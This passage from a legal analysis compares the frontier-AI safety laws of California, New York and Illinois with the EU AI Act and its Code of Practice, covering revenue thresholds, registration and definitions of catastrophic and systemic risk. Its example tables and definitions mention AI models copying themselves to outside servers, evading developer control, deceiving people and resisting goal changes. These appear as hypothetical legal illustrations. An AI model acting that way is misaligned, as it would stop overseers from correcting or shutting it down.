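Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company has some time to prepare. A frontier developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 does not become a large developer until 1 January 2028. The acts give it no further time after that date to write a framework, so it should start drafting during 2027. Press reports are a poor guide to when a company will cross the threshold, because they often give annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A start-up that earned $50 million in December has annualized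 revenue of $600 million, but its total for the year may be far below the threshold.

An acquisition can remove this delay. If a company with billions in revenue buys a small frontier developer in July, the two become affiliates the day the sale closes, and their combined revenue for the previous year is already above $500 million. The wording could arguably be read to count only companies that were affiliates during the previous year, but a buyer would take a risk by relying on that reading.

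California's revenue threshold was $100 million until the last weeks before SB 53 passed. The committee's analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The company in the first section's example, with $200 million in revenue, would have needed a framework under the earlier threshold. Another change removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology conducts a yearly review and can only recommend changes to the legislature.

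New York's first text, as Cooley describes it, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate. A developer that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had hardly any revenue would have met that test, though it is not a large developer under the current text. By a rough calculation, training that model would cost about $225 million. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed does about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so the training would take about 112 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

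### Providers in the EU

The EU's duties fall on the provider, which need not be the company that trained the model. A retailer that pays a contractor to train a model and then sells the model under its own brand is the provider. The state laws would more naturally treat the contractor as the frontier developer, because their definitions are based on who trained the model.

The EU rules apply to providers of any size, but size affects how a provider can comply. Article 56 of the AI Act requires reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. The Code of Practice therefore allows small and medium-sized companies, and small mid-caps (the next size up), to comply in simplified ways and to ask the AI Office for help with evaluations. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no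 more than €129 million in assets. The Code also excuses any provider from using outside evaluators if it cannot find adequate ones, according to CSIS, and a small company is more likely to have that difficulty.

The maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for small providers than for large ones, because it is at least €15 million regardless of turnover. For a provider with an annual turnover of €70 million, that is more than a fifth of the year's turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the actual fine could be far lower.

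### Territory and exemptions

New York's act applies only to models that are at least partly developed, deployed or operated in the state. This is broader than Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, which refers to models that developers make available in New York. A company that trains a model in Texas for internal use seems to fall outside the act, unless some of its researchers work on the model from an office in Manhattan, because the model is then partly developed in New York. Selling access to New York customers over the internet would almost certainly count as deploying the model there.

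California's act has no territorial clause. Cooley points out that the state's courts generally presume that a state law does not apply to conduct outside the state, so a developer with no presence in California could contest its duties under the act. The many leading laboratories headquartered in the state can't make that argument.

Both laws could also face a constitutional challenge. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down state laws that excessively burden trade between states, even if Congress has not legislated on the subject. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that proposals in California and New York risked doing this, in part by raising costs for small developers with no ties to either state. That complaint is weaker against the current laws, because a small developer has no duties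 unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations, and New York also requires a connection between the model and the state.

New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. The university exemption does not cover institutions in other states or a professor's start-up.

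California has no academic exemption, and some private universities take in well over the $500 million a year set by its revenue test, through tuition, research grants and hospital income. If one of them trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have to publish a framework, while a start-up with the same model and revenue below the threshold would not. This is unlikely to happen soon, because academic laboratories rarely have close to that much compute.

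### Four companies

The following four companies are invented. All offer their models in the EU and the United States.

- **A start-up** has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $80 million in revenue.
- **A cloud company** has $60 billion in revenue. Its own largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations, and it hosts frontier models for other developers.
- **A foreign open-weight developer**, which posts its model's weights for anyone to download, used 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It earns $900 million a year, mostly from online games, and has no office in the EU or the United States.
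- **A subsidiary** of a listed carmaker has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It has $5 million in revenue and its parent has $40 billion.

| Company | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start-up** | All systemic-risk duties | Frontier developer; no framework | Frontier developer; no framework | Frontier developer; no framework |
| **Cloud company** | All systemic-risk duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
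| **Foreign open-weight developer** | All systemic-risk duties | Large frontier developer, if the act reaches it | Large frontier developer; must register | Large frontier developer, if the act reaches it |
| **Subsidiary** | All systemic-risk duties | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer; must register | Large frontier developer |

The Illinois results depend on the assumption that the state's definitions work like California's. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the two states define a frontier model the same way.

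The start-up has the largest gap between its European and state duties. In Europe it has the same duties as OpenAI, although it could qualify as a small mid-cap and ask to comply in simpler ways. In the states it publishes a short transparency report and reports any incidents. SB 53's old $100 million figure would not have changed this, but New York's old spending test probably would have.

In California and New York, the cloud company's revenue doesn't matter because the company is not a frontier developer, and hosting other companies' models doesn't make it one. If it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer that day, because its revenue is already far above the revenue threshold. In the EU, it is the provider of its own model, and the companies whose models it hosts remain the providers of theirs.

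The foreign developer's position is the least certain. Posting weights for anyone to copy clearly counts as deploying the model under the state laws. New York's act also covers a model that is "operating" in the state, which happens as soon as someone there downloads and runs it. But the developer could argue that a California court should not apply SB 53 to work it did abroad. Even if that argument failed, California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

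EU law is clearer about foreign developers, because posting a model's weights for download counts as placing the model on the market. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before releasing the model.

The subsidiary is a large frontier developer because the carmaker's revenue counts toward its total, even though nearly all of that revenue comes from cars. The framework duty falls on the subsidiary because it trained the model. Owning the subsidiary does not make the parent a frontier developer, although the parent may well have to approve the budget for the commitments in the framework. In the EU, the subsidiary also could not claim the help available to small companies, because a controlling parent's figures normally count toward the EU's size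 limits.

### Registration in New York

Registration in New York will provide the first official evidence of which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. The state's Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal, run by its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act.

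Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out the full registration duty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The carmaker's subsidiary would therefore have much less to disclose than a private laboratory with a dozen venture investors.

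A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The section also allows other penalties. As written, the daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The legislature presumably meant a large developer's frontier model, but a company contesting a penalty might point to the missing definition.

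The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. That duty takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, so for now the evidence on which companies are covered comes from press reports and outside estimates, which disagree. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, found only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. On that count, only xAI and OpenAI would be large frontier developers, not Anthropic. The count is uncertain, because Epoch AI's earlier estimate put GPT-4.5 below the threshold.

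The published list should be better evidence than these estimates, since each developer knows how much compute it used. But it will omit developers that wrongly believe they are exempt, frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue, and large frontier developers whose models have no connection to New York. A company near the compute threshold might also register as a precaution, so being listed would not prove that it has trained a frontier model.

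### The case for and against a revenue test

Supporters of the revenue test want to spare small companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that California designed its two thresholds to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies and less capable systems. Revenue is also easy to establish. A company already calculates it for its accounts and taxes, and investors and regulators can often check it, whereas developers tend to keep their compute spending secret. A company with large revenue also usually has many customers, so more people might misuse its models.

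Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, however. If the start-up's model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous whether the company had $80 million in revenue or $800 million. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he similarly warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The act he signed a year later requires frameworks only from large companies.

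The CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, has objected that the California and New York bills focus on large developers and neglect both the risks from smaller developers' models and the changes other companies make to models after release. The objection is sound, but the association joined a letter opposing California's bill and asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's, so it was not asking for wider coverage.

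The argument about burdens is also weaker than it looks. At the chip prices assumed above, even a model that barely passes 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million to train. A company that can raise this much can afford to write a framework, particularly as the state laws let it choose its own tests and thresholds. The exemption most benefits well-funded laboratories that have trained a frontier model but have not yet sold much. New York's spending test would have covered them, although it was harder for outsiders to check.

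So far, the revenue test seems to have exempted few companies, if any. Both developers in CSIS's count have revenue far above $500 million. Smaller companies have been exempt almost entirely because they fall below the compute threshold. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below it, even though American government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models would still have been exempt without the revenue test.

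This will change as chips become cheaper and more developers pass 10^26 operations. Some will have less than $500 million in revenue, which will exempt them from the states' requirement to write a framework. The exemption will save less work for those that also sell in Europe, because the EU already requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and those that sign the Code of Practice must write a framework anyway. They would still not have to register in New York or risk a state attorney general suing them for breaking their own framework.

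## What the state laws count as catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words. Each act describes a safety framework as protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a large developer's framework need not address harms outside that definition. The rules for developers' incident reports to the states also use this definition.

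In the enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
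- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model would do at least one of three things. It would give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Four exclusions then remove some risks that would otherwise qualify.

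### Foreseeable, material and contributing

A model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone, because the definition covers harm that could happen. The acts do not define "foreseeable" or "material", and they set no probability threshold. A court would probably start with the meaning of "foreseeable" in negligence law, where a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it.

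"Material" is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. The developer could consider that risk immaterial because the chance is so small, or material because the harm is so large, and the acts don't settle which is right. A developer that plays down such a risk in public has some protection, since the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

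The word "material" also applies to the developer's contribution. The model need not be the main cause of the harm. A terrorist who gets help from a model still needs supplies, a workplace and the intent to kill. The model's contribution would surely be material if it solved a problem that had stopped him, but not if it only corrected the spelling in his notes. It is less clear whether saving him a month of reading would count.

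The definition lists storage among the developer's activities, so it can cover harm done with stolen models. If poor security lets a thief copy a model's weights and use the model to make a nerve agent that kills people, the way the developer stored the weights contributed to the deaths.

### The harm figures

The most natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together, so a gas attack on a train that killed 12 people and seriously injured 45 would pass the threshold with 57. Readers who rely on summaries could miss this. The September 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opens by describing catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out injuries. It gives the full definition a few pages later.

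The laws set separate thresholds for casualties and property damage. An attack that injures 40 people and destroys $900 million in property meets neither threshold. The victims and the property can be anywhere in the world. New York's act applies only to models with a connection to the state, but the harm does not have to happen there.

None of the acts defines "serious injury". Their incident-reporting provisions refer to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", but the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include the word "bodily" or "physical". A lawyer could therefore argue that it covers severe psychiatric harm. This would rarely matter, because the harm must come from one of the listed kinds of conduct, and a chatbot that deepens its users' delusions usually does none of these.

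The acts require more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so exactly 50 casualties or exactly $1 billion is not enough. A common mistake is to read the casualty threshold as "50 or more". California's earlier bill did include its damage figure, using the words "at least $500 million", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The mistake hardly affects a risk assessment, because nobody can forecast casualties that precisely. It matters slightly more in a published framework, because a developer that writes "50 or more" commits to managing a slightly wider set of risks than the law requires, and the attorney general can enforce that commitment.

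### Harm and conduct are both required

A more serious misreading treats the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the harm figures, so that any cyberattack by a model, or any escape from control, is a catastrophic risk. The layout of the statutes makes this easy to do, because the figures come first and a list of conduct follows, introduced by "any of the following". Those words mean that any one kind of conduct is enough. They do not remove the need for the harm:

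The state laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or listed crime without supervision, or evading control.

The table applies this test to five invented incidents, each involving a frontier model.

| Incident | Enough harm? | Listed conduct? | Within the definition? |
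|---|---|---|---|
| A model guides a user through making a nerve agent, which kills 60 people | Yes | Yes, weapons help | Yes |
| An agent left alone to raise money steals $1.4 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange | Yes | Yes, theft | Yes |
| A model copies itself to an outside server, and its developer deletes the copy before it does any damage | No | Yes, evading control | No |
| Engineers rely on a model's faulty calculation, and a bridge collapses and kills 80 people | Yes | No | No |
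| A model helps someone build a truck bomb from fertiliser, which kills 90 people | Yes | No, because the bomb is a conventional weapon | No |

The model that copied itself did too little harm to count as catastrophic, but the incident may be evidence that the same model could foreseeably escape again and do much more harm. That larger risk could be catastrophic, and the developer would then have to manage it.

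### The three kinds of conduct

The legislature chose these kinds of conduct by looking for marginal risk, which is danger beyond what society already accepts from older tools such as search engines. An expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended this approach. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each kind of conduct once required expert knowledge that a frontier model can now supply.

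**Help with weapons.** "Expert-level assistance" most naturally means help as good as an expert could give, whoever receives it. This includes ordinary misuse, where a person is in charge throughout. The committee's evidence includes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also produced detailed protocols for making them.

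Its evidence on chemical weapons fits the act less well. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design AI system to favour toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A specialised system like that is not designed for general output, so it would not be a foundation model, let alone a frontier model, and the act would not cover the risk that the experiment demonstrated.

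**Unsupervised attacks and crimes.** A model's cyberattack counts only if it happens with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Any human's oversight can qualify, including the attacker's. If a criminal gang uses a model to attack a power grid, choosing the targets and approving every step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition even if it causes $3 billion in damage. The definition does cover the attack if the gang gives the order and then leaves the model alone. It is less clear whether glancing at the model's progress once a day would be meaningful oversight.

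This large gap was not in the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025. According to the committee, that version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about oversight. The committee's September analysis still cites a model's ability to write the code for a virus as a reason for the definition. Under the final text, writing such code for a human attacker is not enough to meet the definition.

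The list of crimes also got shorter. The July version covered extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony", a category that in California includes arson. The final text names only murder, assault, extortion and theft. If an AI agent deliberately burned down $2 billion worth of warehouses without killing or seriously injuring anyone, the July version would probably have covered it. The final text would cover it only if the fire also involved a cyberattack or the agent had evaded control.

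It is also unclear how to apply the idea of a crime to a model, because a crime such as murder depends on a state of mind as well as a death. SB 1047 addressed this by referring to a hypothetical human who acted "with the requisite mental state", but the current acts omit those words. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant vents poisonous gas to meet a production target, and 60 people die. A person who did this might be guilty of murder if they knew the gas would kill people, but not if they vented it by mistake. To apply the definition, a court would have to decide what the agent knew or assume that it had the necessary intent.

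**Evading control** covers a model that escapes the control of its developer or user, whether or not anyone is supervising it and whether or not its conduct resembles a crime. The model itself has to do the evading, which arguably excludes cases where a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards or a thief copies its weights. The risk in those cases can still qualify if the model then helps to make a weapon or carries out an unsupervised attack.

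### The exclusions

**Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the information, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, it is unclear whether the website or the chatbot counts as the source.

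The words "substantially similar form" limit this exclusion considerably. If 200 scientific papers each describe one step in making a pathogen and a model combines them into a single working protocol, every fact is already public but the protocol is new. The committee's reasoning supports a narrow reading, since it contrasts a search engine that directs people to information with a model that synthesises it. Advice on why a particular experiment failed would also be hard to find in any book. The exclusion applies only to information, so it does not protect the developer of an agent that orders the ingredients.

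The California and New York acts exclude lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk. If the US military lawfully uses a frontier model to plan a strike, for example, the risk to the people it targets does not count. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body.

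**No material contribution.** The acts exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are one part of a large product. For example, if a factory's control software fails and causes an explosion, the developer of the model that wrote the factory's weekly reports is not responsible.

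**Loss of equity value.** A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million in equipment and reduces the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts. All three acts put this exclusion in a separate section from the definition.

The exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity were late additions to SB 53. The committee lists them among the changes made to address opponents' objections.

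### Only frontier models count

Under the definition, both the developer's activities and the incident must involve a frontier model. A model below the compute threshold therefore cannot legally pose a catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is. A large frontier developer with one model above 10^26 operations and five below needs a framework only for the one above.

In July 2025, California's bill defined catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models, so once a developer had trained one model above the compute threshold, its smaller models counted too. The legislature excluded those smaller models from the definition before passing the bill.

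SB 53's protections for employees are in California's Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk. In Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which shows the code as it stood on 1 January 2026, the definition is the same as the act's main one except that it says "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", so it also covers foundation models that are not frontier models. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can therefore have legal protection when reporting a danger from a model that the developer's framework does not need to mention. The protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not apply to anyone at a company that has never trained a frontier model.

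### What differs between the states

The three states' definitions of catastrophic risk are identical except for punctuation and the way numbers are written. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four crimes as the other two states' laws. The laws differ in the provisions around the definition.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
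| **Harm figures** | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| **Listed crimes** | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same | Same |
| **Loss of equity** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Access that is not deployment** | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same | Also mainly for research |
| **Clause on other causes of harm** | None | A large developer may argue that someone or something else was responsible | None |
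| **Definition for employee reports** | Wider, covering all foundation models | No such provisions | Same as the main definition |

Illinois's narrower meaning of "deploy" has little effect on what counts as catastrophic risk, because the definition also covers developing, storing and using a model. New York's clause on other causes, in the State Senate's published text, probably changes little either. It preserves an argument that developers could also make in the other two states, since neither forbids it.

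The acts may also differ in what they mean by "assault". They refer to "the crime of" assault without saying whose criminal law applies, and the three states define it differently. In New York, assault generally means actually injuring someone. In California, it means attempting to injure someone, and in Illinois, it means making someone reasonably expect to be struck or otherwise harmed. An AI agent that secretly poisoned 60 people without killing them would fit New York's definition more easily than Illinois's, because Illinois treats the injury itself as battery. A court might well avoid this result by giving the word its everyday meaning, and a developer has no good reason to write its framework around the difference.

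### Where the figures came from

The equivalent term in SB 1047 was "critical harm". The table shows how the figures changed between that bill and the final text of SB 53.

| Text | People killed or injured | Damage | Harm over several incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, June 2024** | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Counted for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the incidents were related |
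| **SB 53, July 2025** | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Counted within one "scheme, or course of conduct" |
| **SB 53, as enacted** | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Not mentioned |

As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in June 2024, critical harm was wider than catastrophic risk in several respects. It included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure even when a person was in charge of them, and it had a final category, which SB 53 lacks, for other grave harms of comparable severity. It was narrower in one respect, because a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon had to cause mass casualties. A radiological device that made a city district unusable without killing many people would not have fit that category, but it qualifies under SB 53 if the property loss exceeds $1 billion.

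The definition mattered much more in SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, so adding a few more risks to the definition burdens them far less.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill's threshold of 100 casualties, saying that a high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". By September the threshold was 50, and the committee's analysis no longer included that sentence. The committee gave no reason for the change. Its list of recent amendments does not mention the new threshold, perhaps because the list covers ways legislators had narrowed the bill, and halving the threshold widened it.

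The change probably came before the bill's major rewrite on 5 September. Another California Legislature analysis already gives the figure as 50 but still uses the term "safety and security protocol" for the developer's document, which the rewrite renamed "frontier AI framework".

New York also started with 100 and changed it to 50 when it copied California's definitions, which Illinois then copied too. The figure in all three laws therefore comes from a choice California's legislators made in the summer of 2025. They do not seem to have recorded their reasons in these analyses.

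The difference between thresholds of 50 and 100 people is unlikely to matter for pandemics, which could kill far more than 100. It matters more for chemical attacks, since one in a single building or train might seriously harm 60 or 70 people.

### What the definition leaves open

Several terms in the definition could be read broadly or narrowly. California's act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broader readings in that state. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier models and developers each year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so its review may not clarify these terms. New York's new office can make rules and might use them to clarify the terms.

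**Harm spread over many incidents.** The acts do not define where one incident ends and another begins. If an agent uses the same software flaw to shut down 400 hospitals in one night, a court could reasonably call that a single incident. If an agent steals $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, a single incident would be much harder to find, even though the total is $1.2 billion. Under the July 2025 wording, the thefts could have counted together as one course of conduct. Because the legislature removed that wording, a court may conclude that it meant to exclude such cases.

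The same problem arises when unconnected people misuse a model. If three terrorists each get help from the same model and each kill 20 people with a chemical weapon, 60 people have died but no single incident has killed more than 50. A slow disaster can still count as a single incident. If a pandemic began with one release, all the deaths arise from that incident, even if they occur over years.

**Indirect deaths.** Suppose an unsupervised agent attacks a hospital network's computers, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and 70 more patients die that month than usual. Deaths from delayed treatment should count even though the model did not kill anyone directly, because under the definition it is enough that the developer's activity materially contributes to deaths "arising from" the incident. Proving the link afterwards would be difficult, because the figure of 70 comes from comparing totals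 and may not show which patients would have lived without the attack. But a developer assessing the risk in advance only needs to estimate how many people such an attack could kill, and it would be unwise to leave indirect deaths out of that estimate.

**Property damage.** The acts define property as "tangible or intangible", so it should include data, software and trade secrets as well as buildings. Money presumably counts too. The July version of SB 53 referred to "damage to rights in money or property", and although the final text drops the word "money", it still lists theft and extortion. (The committee's September commentary repeats the older phrase, so it is a poor guide to the final wording.)

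It is less clear whether lost income counts toward the $1 billion threshold. If an attack on a payment network destroys $200 million in equipment and data and costs shops $2 billion in sales, the total exceeds $1 billion only if the lost sales count. The natural reading is that they don't, because a shop that could not sell its goods still has them and has lost income, not property. On that reading, some of the most expensive cyberattacks would not reach the threshold.

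The acts also give no method for valuing losses. A destroyed factory could be valued at its market price or at the higher cost of rebuilding it. If an agent steals $1.2 billion and the police recover $400 million, the loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold before the recovery but not after it. A stolen trade secret is even harder to value, because the owner still has the information but may have lost most of the benefit of keeping it secret. The threshold does not rise with inflation, so each year slightly less damage will be enough to reach it.

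## What the EU counts as systemic risk

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk contains no casualty or damage figure. It also covers harms that the state laws leave out, such as damage to elections and fundamental rights. Because the definition is short and abstract, the Code of Practice adds a procedure for finding systemic risks and names four that every signatory must assess.

### The definition, element by element

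The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reprints the definition from Article 3(65) of the Act and divides it into three "essential characteristics". A systemic risk:

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
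- has effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products.

A systemic risk must be **specific to high-impact capabilities**, which Article 3(64) ties to the most advanced models, so a risk counts only if it comes from what the leading models can do. Coaching a novice through every failed step of growing a virus might qualify, but writing convincing spam probably doesn't, because much weaker models can do it.

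The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter consider this the core of the definition. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they write that they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier.

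On that reading, a risk can stop being systemic while remaining just as dangerous. If free models in 2028 can do what only the best could do in 2026, a provider might argue that the risk is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities. The state laws rule out a similar argument, because a developer cannot claim their exclusion for public information by pointing to another company's chatbot. In the EU, a signatory making the argument would still have to assess the four named risks. The argument could affect the result of that assessment, however, because the Code lists the capabilities of other models on the market among the information a provider can use.

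**Significant impact on the Union market.** Most of the harms in the definition are not economic, despite the word "market". Because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, it makes little sense to count a model's reach without any negative effect, although the wording seems to allow this. More plausibly, wide reach can make a small harm significant. An error that costs each user €5 is trivial if it affects 1,000 users, but costs €1 billion in total if it affects 200 million.

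EU law requires the impact to occur in the EU, whereas the state laws count victims anywhere. This difference will rarely change an assessment, because a model that could help someone release nerve gas in Chicago could also help someone do so in Milan.

The EU definition concerns risks that can spread at scale. Suppose a model often gets drug doses wrong and 4,000 health apps rely on it. Each app passes the error on to its own users, and no single event has to be large. The state laws instead focus on a single large incident.

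A gas attack on one building fits this third element awkwardly, because the model's help spreads through the value chain but the attack itself does not. Anyone who can use the model or a product built on it could get the same instructions. The Code removes this difficulty by explicitly naming chemical weapons as a systemic risk.

The definition sets no minimum probability, so a signatory of the Code has to assess even a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help start a pandemic. Under the state laws, a developer might call that risk immaterial. The signatory takes the low probability into account later, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

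The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that financial systemic risk arises from connections inside the financial system, whereas the AI Act also covers a model's effects on the society around it. A chain reaction is no longer necessary, and the Code lists "compounding or cascading" effects only as a contributing characteristic, along with speed, irreversibility and three others.

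### The examples in recital 110

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that can control physical systems. The recital is part of the Act's preamble, which explains the articles but cannot override them.

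The recital comes closest to measuring size when it describes a chain reaction whose harm reaches "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. Because of the words "up to", this is not a minimum. The recital also mentions bias that poses risks to individuals. A biased decision about one person would hardly be systemic, but the same bias could be if it occurred in every bank that uses the model.

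### How providers identify systemic risks

Providers that sign the Code identify risks in two ways. They must include the four named risks, and they must also search for others. For the search, a provider does the following:

1. It lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It takes account of how the model and similar ones behave, past incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.
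2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The Code gives 37 possible sources, such as the ability to evade oversight, a tendency to collude with other models, and the number of users.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

The provider then writes scenarios for every systemic risk, both those named in advance and those it found itself. The scenarios describe how the harm could come about, and the provider uses them to estimate the harm's probability and severity. It must complete the whole assessment at least once before it places the model on the market.

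The Code gives examples of risks for the provider to consider when making its list, including risks to privacy, public mental health and the environment, and risks from discrimination, concentrated power and child sexual abuse material. A risk isn't systemic just because it is among the examples. Image generators far behind the frontier can produce sexual images of real people without their consent, so a provider could reasonably conclude that this harm is serious but not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would have to explain its reasoning, because the report it sends to the AI Office before release must describe how it searched for risks.

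A company that has not signed the Code must still assess systemic risks under the Act. It has only the definition and the recital to work from, and would have to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

### The four named risks

The Code calls these risks "specified", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must always assess them.

**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** risks arise when a model helps to bring about an attack or an accident with such materials. A model poses this risk if it makes an attack much easier for people who intend harm, or much more damaging, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

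**Loss of control** is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and the model's resistance to having its goals changed.

**Cyber offence** means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by automating the discovery of software flaws or letting an attacker strike many more targets.

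**Harmful manipulation** is "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting can all qualify.

An earlier draft of the Code required signatories to treat a fifth risk, large-scale illegal discrimination, as systemic, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The final text lists discrimination only as an example for providers to consider when they identify systemic risks themselves, so a provider can decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

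### How the EU and state harms compare

The table matches the Code's four risks with the conduct the state laws list. Every entry in the middle column also has to meet the states' harm thresholds.

| Risk named in the Code | Closest conduct in the state laws | What the EU adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** | Expert-level help in making or releasing such a weapon | Accidents, and help below expert level that still makes an attack much easier |
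| **Loss of control** | Evading the control of the developer or user | A model that people can't reliably correct or shut down, even if it hurts nobody |
| **Cyber offence** | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Attacks that people direct |
| **Harmful manipulation** | None | The whole category |
| **None of the four** | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight | Nothing; the provider has to find these risks in its own search |

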